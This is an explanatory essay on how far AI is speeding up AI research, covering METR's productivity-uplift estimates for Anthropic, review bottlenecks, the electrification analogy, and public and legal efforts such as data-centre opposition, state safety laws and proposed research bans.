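The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged into the company's shared codebase was flat from 2021 to 2024. It then reached 2.5 times that level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter of that year.

The eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out by how much. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, a standard economic model gives the uplift U as

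U = M^β

If half of the time is spent on coding and AI helps only with code, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula also makes an assumption about how well code can replace other work, but Kwa found that this hardly affects the uplift. If code is a poor substitute for thinking and planning, researchers would spend less time on it as it got easier to write, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. The time freed for other work would give an uplift of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time on it, so AI would need to make coding only about four times as fast, and the uplift would be 3.07. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, an eightfold rise would be impossible, because the amount of code could at most double.

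This part of the analysis is convincing, but it treats every new line of code as being as useful as an old one. Kwa discusses several reasons to doubt that:

- AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines for each completed task, though the sample was small. With both corrections, the uplift is about 1.8 to 2.1.
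- Cheap code tempts people to write things they barely need. METR's own staff have built web pages for viewing their agents' work and redone a project's statistics for a single check.
- Writing code with AI can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than their research needs.

Kwa fixes the share of time spent on coding at one half, which understates how much that share matters. The table applies the simple formula to several values. In the last row, AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code and half of it is useless.

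| Real increase in useful code | Coding was 30% of work | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 4.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
| 2.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |

Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he thinks an uplift below two is unlikely. Others at METR disagree. His estimate is reasonable, but the table shows that two modest corrections can bring the uplift below two. Some of the merged code also goes into products that Anthropic sells, which earn money but don't directly improve its research. But if AI also made all the other work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's figure of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

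METR found a similar gap when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast, but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason may be that people take on less important tasks because AI makes them quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days. Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

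Estimates also differ on how much a given uplift speeds up the whole company. In April Anthropic said that doubling its overall pace through AI assistance would take about a 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times what it then observed. Greenblatt guessed about fivefold in the Redwood Research post, and Kwa gets 3.5-fold from one of Greenblatt's formulas. By August, Anthropic privately estimated the overall speed-up at just under twofold. Nobody there seems to have reported an uplift anywhere near 40-fold, so the April figure was probably much too high.

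Review is now one of the limits on Anthropic's progress. Anthropic says an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before engineers merge it. The company tested this reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website, so people still have to look for the rest. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, although Claude supplied some of the ratings behind those figures. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. As that share grows, progress depends more on how many tasks one person can supervise well.

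### Firms outside the laboratories

Ordinary software companies face the same difficulty with less help. Before they can release new code, somebody has to test it, integrate it with the rest of the product and decide that it is ready. If a firm's developers write three times as much code but its testers can handle only a third more, releases can rise by at most a third, and the rest of the code has to wait. Managers can't solve this by ordering developers to submit more changes, since a developer can meet that target by splitting one change into two. Customers also have to want the product once it is released.

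Any gain is harder still to see across whole firms. In the survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), nine in ten saw no effect on productivity or employment over three years. Programmers could still have made large gains. If programming makes up 5 percent of a firm's costs and AI halves the cost of the same work, total costs fall by 2.5 percent, which an executive could easily miss. The three years also include a long period before coding agents were much use. The survey is good evidence that AI had not yet changed most firms, but weaker evidence about how they will respond to the agents of late 2026. The technical workers METR surveyed thought the gain was growing. Their median estimate was that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

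### Why factories took decades to gain from electricity

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electric motors to argue that slow results from computers didn't have to mean the technology was disappointing. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied more than half by about 1919, and factory productivity didn't rise quickly until the 1920s. David attributed roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

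Long metal shafts carried a steam engine's power through the factory. The shafts wasted energy, so owners built upwards and packed the machines close to them, with the machines that used the most power nearest the engine. The first electric motors turned the same shafts, or each drove a group of machines, which saved some fuel but left the building and the work much as they were.

The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then spread out on one floor, with machines arranged in the order of the production steps. Removing the overhead shafts made room for skylights and cranes. Workers could stop one machine for repairs while the others kept running.

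David gives several reasons why this took so long. Existing factories still worked and their owners had already paid for them, so tearing them down made sense only when they wore out or the business was growing. Electricity from power stations was also expensive for many years. And architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new kind of factory, mostly by building some.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the same history in *AI as Normal Technology*. But unlike the electric motor, AI might help to redesign the work around it. Whether that shortens the delay depends on which of David's causes matters most for AI.

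Old equipment should hold offices back less than drive shafts held back factories. An office may still have decades-old software that staff are reluctant to change, but AI is good at working on such software. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. A firm could use agents in the same way to replace the old programs that make reorganisation difficult.

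AI could also draft, in an afternoon, a hundred new ways to organise an insurance office. Finding out which ones work would take much longer, because the firm has to try them on real claims and see how many customers complain. The firm also has to decide who will approve payments and what happens to the people who used to approve them. A more capable model can advise on these decisions, but staff who expect to lose out have good reason to resist. AI also needs upkeep, though far less than XCON, where dozens of rules changed every week.

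New firms may matter more than existing firms that reorganise, because they can organise around AI from the start. Anthropic expects that a 100-person company will increasingly be able to do the work of a 1,000-person one. If so, customers could move to these companies without waiting for older ones to change. This would happen fastest in software, where a new product can reach customers immediately, and more slowly in medicine or banking, where new firms need licences and customers' trust. AI may well shorten the delay from decades to years in some industries, but there is no good reason to expect the delay to disappear everywhere.

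### Skills that speed up research and skills that move the economy

Models might also get better at AI research without becoming more useful to customers, however well organisations adapt. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises output in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds the research loop, and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't include broad capability.

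Even if algorithms improve at an accelerating rate, broad capability accelerates only if each improvement still adds enough to it. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens otherwise. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes half as long as the last but adds only half as much broad capability.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Gain in broad capability | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
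| 1st | 12 months | 8 points | 0.67 points |
| 2nd | 6 months | 4 points | 0.67 points |
| 3rd | 3 months | 2 points | 0.67 points |
| 4th | 1.5 months | 1 point | 0.67 points |

Research inside this laboratory is accelerating rapidly, but its customers see the same steady progress as before. If the gains shrank any faster, customers would see progress slow.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could cause such a split. An agent that changes a training program can immediately measure whether it runs faster, but one that advises a hospital on staffing may wait months for a result and may have no record of what experienced managers know. They also point out that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

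But they call the division between the two kinds of skill a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include a good deal of mathematics and programming, which would affect the economy directly. Progress could later spread to work that is harder to check. For example, an agent that learns to run a long research project without losing track may also get better at running a long audit. Anthropic expects the skills needed for automated AI research to transfer to the rest of science. The two kinds of skill are therefore unlikely to separate completely, though the gap between them could still be large.

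An AI laboratory might escape organisational limits that still hold back its customers. It can rebuild its routines around each new model, work mainly on problems with measurable answers and benefit immediately from narrow skills. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, whereas most executives reported no effect. These results are consistent with that idea but don't prove it, because the executives were describing earlier years and METR measured well-specified tasks, where a narrow acceleration would show up first.

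Companies could test the first half of this claim by counting how many of their agents' ideas end up in a core training run. If agents produce ten times as many experiments but the number of adopted improvements stays flat, the laboratory isn't absorbing the extra work. Measuring how long finished changes wait for a reviewer would show whether review is the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also want staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers, which would show which kinds of staff have become scarce. METR proposes taking away some workers' AI tools for a month instead of asking them to imagine working without them.

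Among customers, the most informative comparison would be between young firms that grew up with AI agents and older firms in the same trade. If only the young firms become much more productive, the models are capable enough and the obstacle is reorganisation, as it was with electric motors. If neither group improves while AI research keeps accelerating, the models probably lack the broad skills those firms need. If the older firms improve almost as quickly as the young ones, AI is spreading without the long delay that David described.

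## Whether public opposition and law can stop the loop

An AI laboratory can fix a slow review process by itself, but it can't overrule a town council that refuses to let it build. Nuclear power met this kind of refusal in 1978, when Austrians voted, by a margin of about one percentage point, against opening a finished power station, and it has never run.

Opponents of AI can try to block data centres, restrict the release of models, or ban the research that produces better ones. By December 2026 American communities had stopped many data centres, and three states had passed safety laws for the largest developers, but no American law banned the research.

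### Blocking data centres

Data centres are the easiest target, because they need local permits and compete with their neighbours for electricity and water. Fortune (2026) reported in May that cancellations of American projects rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in the first three months of 2026. In June InternetUA's *Бунт проти технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article in The Economist, put the value of blocked data centres worldwide at almost $100 billion.

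Newer counts are much higher, even for the United States alone. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) found that developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of investment that year after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September. Roughly half of the projects that met such opposition in 2026 were cancelled.

Other trackers get different totals. The climate company Relae counted 16 projects stopped between July and September, worth $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and used zoning bans against four, while developers withdrew the other five. Data Center Watch, which also counts delays, found 75 blocked or delayed projects in the first quarter and 45 in the second, according to TechSpot's *AI data center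 boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Some projects go ahead despite local opposition. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later.

State governments have also tried to restrict data centres. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, put a one-year pause on state environmental permits for new data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul in early December. Maine's legislature had approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

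A pause on data centres can be short, as it was in Texas. In August, Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until the state had audited the data centres that wanted to join its power grid. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) describes the scale of the audit. By mid-November, environmental regulators were reviewing permits again, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). However, during the campaign, the state's next governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions.

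In November, voters went against data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures counted in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Most of these votes were in places where the issue was already controversial, so they are weak evidence of opinion across the whole country. But some local governments now act before anyone proposes a project. Independence County in Arkansas, for example, has banned new data centres through 2031, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

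The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The table shows how much opposition could slow AI down if it blocked a fixed share of each year's additions and nobody built the missing capacity elsewhere.

| Share of new capacity blocked | Growth per year | Time to reach ten times today's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 times | 23 months |
| 25% | 2.7 times | 28 months |
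| 50% | 2.15 times | 36 months |
| 90% | 1.2 times | 11 years |

The largest American technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. If the cancelled $260 billion would otherwise have come on top of that, opponents blocked about a quarter of the combined total. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because developers spread the cost of a project over several years and can move to another site. But only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost, so Heatmap News thinks it has undercounted. Either way, opponents would have to block far more to stop the growth, though blocking even a quarter would delay it by several months.

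### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that develop the most capable models, mainly by making them disclose things. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the first two laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) covers the third:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days.
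- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, from 2028.

None of these laws requires a licence to train or release a model. Each company writes its own safety framework and decides how much risk to accept, although publishing the framework lets outsiders check whether the company follows it. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

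As passed in 2025, California's AI law requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. A threshold based on compute therefore covers less as algorithms improve, and a faster research loop would make it outdated sooner.

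### Banning the research

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. According to a November report in the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

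Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would be hard to write because people use the term differently. A ban on any AI that helps build better AI would make today's coding agents illegal in AI laboratories. But if the ban covered only fully autonomous development, a company might comply by having one employee approve each step.

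A better rule might require people to do a meaningful part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if AI could do all the research, regulation might keep people employed in it. Reserving even 5 percent of the work for people would cap the speed-up at twentyfold and prevent the runaway case. Inspectors would need access to the laboratories to enforce the rule.

### The companies' debate about slowing down

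Some of the pressure to slow down comes from inside the companies. Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others said training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but neither committed to a halt. Anthropic also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

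A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals. Companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

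The subscribers may struggle to show that separate public statements were an agreement. But the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage private talks, which a real joint slowdown would need. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid the problem by ordering a slowdown, since companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other to obey the law.

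### Can research continue out of reach?

Restricting a model's release or refusing to buy it wouldn't stop research at a company that uses the model only in its own laboratory. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did so, opponents might not know how far the research had advanced.

But research on this scale needs buildings, power and chips that are hard to hide. If each chip uses about two kilowatts, including cooling, a site at New York's 50-megawatt threshold holds about 25,000 chips, and leading developers need many times that. A government can find such a site from its power connection and trace its chips back to a few manufacturers. The company also needs revenue or investors, and both are harder to keep if it stops selling its best work.

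How much control this gives a government depends on the strength of the loop. If it is still below one, as METR's estimate suggests, blocking new data centres would slow the research. If it passes one, research could keep accelerating in data centres that already have permits, and a moratorium on new ones would come too late to prevent that. The government would then have to order companies to switch off chips or restrict what runs on them. It can't tell from a power bill whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions, so it would need access to the company's records.

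### Competition with China

President Trump has said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). He has also called the opposition a "China PR thing", a claim that experts told PolitiFact was exaggerated. The more serious argument is that China will take the lead if the United States holds back.

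If American companies were six months ahead, they could pause for about that long without falling behind, but a longer pause would require China to pause too. China's shortage of advanced chips might extend this time, but only a little, because using published methods to catch up takes less computing power than discovering them.

China has shown some signs that it might accept limits. In November its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation. The same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But China has not offered to stop, and international promises remain weak. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

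Places within a country also compete with each other. When one county refuses a data centre, another may want the jobs and tax revenue. A national moratorium, which some senior House Democrats have called for, would therefore matter much more than local ones.

### The case for restraint and the case against

Supporters of restraint argue that nobody knows how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and that competing companies won't wait until somebody does. They want to act early because a fast loop would leave less time later. If progress has doubled in speed, a law that takes two years to pass would apply to models that would once have been four years away. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause.

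Opponents of a ban answer that it would deprive people of new medicines and higher incomes, and would leave the most powerful technology to less careful countries. Reason's headline objection to the Sanders bill was that it "would criminalize today's AI". Supporters of data centres add that the centres bring investment, jobs and property tax revenue to places that need them.

The argument about China is a good one against a long halt by the United States alone, but it hardly applies to audits and incident reports, which cost little. The argument about control supports stopping dangerous research, but blocking a data centre in one county is a poor way to do that. Most neighbours object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. A developer that paid for its own power station and used less water could satisfy many of them without slowing AI.

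Public opinion allows politicians to act but doesn't yet force them to. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports a similar majority against building data centers locally. But AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues for American voters in June, according to InternetUA's summary of The Economist. That ranking may have changed since, and a serious accident or large job losses could change it quickly, much as Three Mile Island changed the rules for reactors under construction.

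### Signs that political limits bind

Cancelled projects alone can't show that politics is limiting AI, because developers may build the same capacity somewhere else. Stronger evidence would include:

- The leading developers' total computing capacity grows much more slowly than before, and the cause is permits or power connections, not a shortage of chips.
- New York's pause, due to end in July 2027, becomes permanent, and states with more data centres, such as Texas, copy it.
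- A government forbids a particular training run or release, and the company obeys instead of moving the work abroad.
- The United States and China agree on a limit that inspectors can check.

Whether a company would obey an order to stop a training run is the hardest of these questions to answer, because no American authority has yet tried to stop one at a leading developer. If data centre capacity keeps growing at its old rate while more projects are cancelled, local opposition is mainly changing where companies build.
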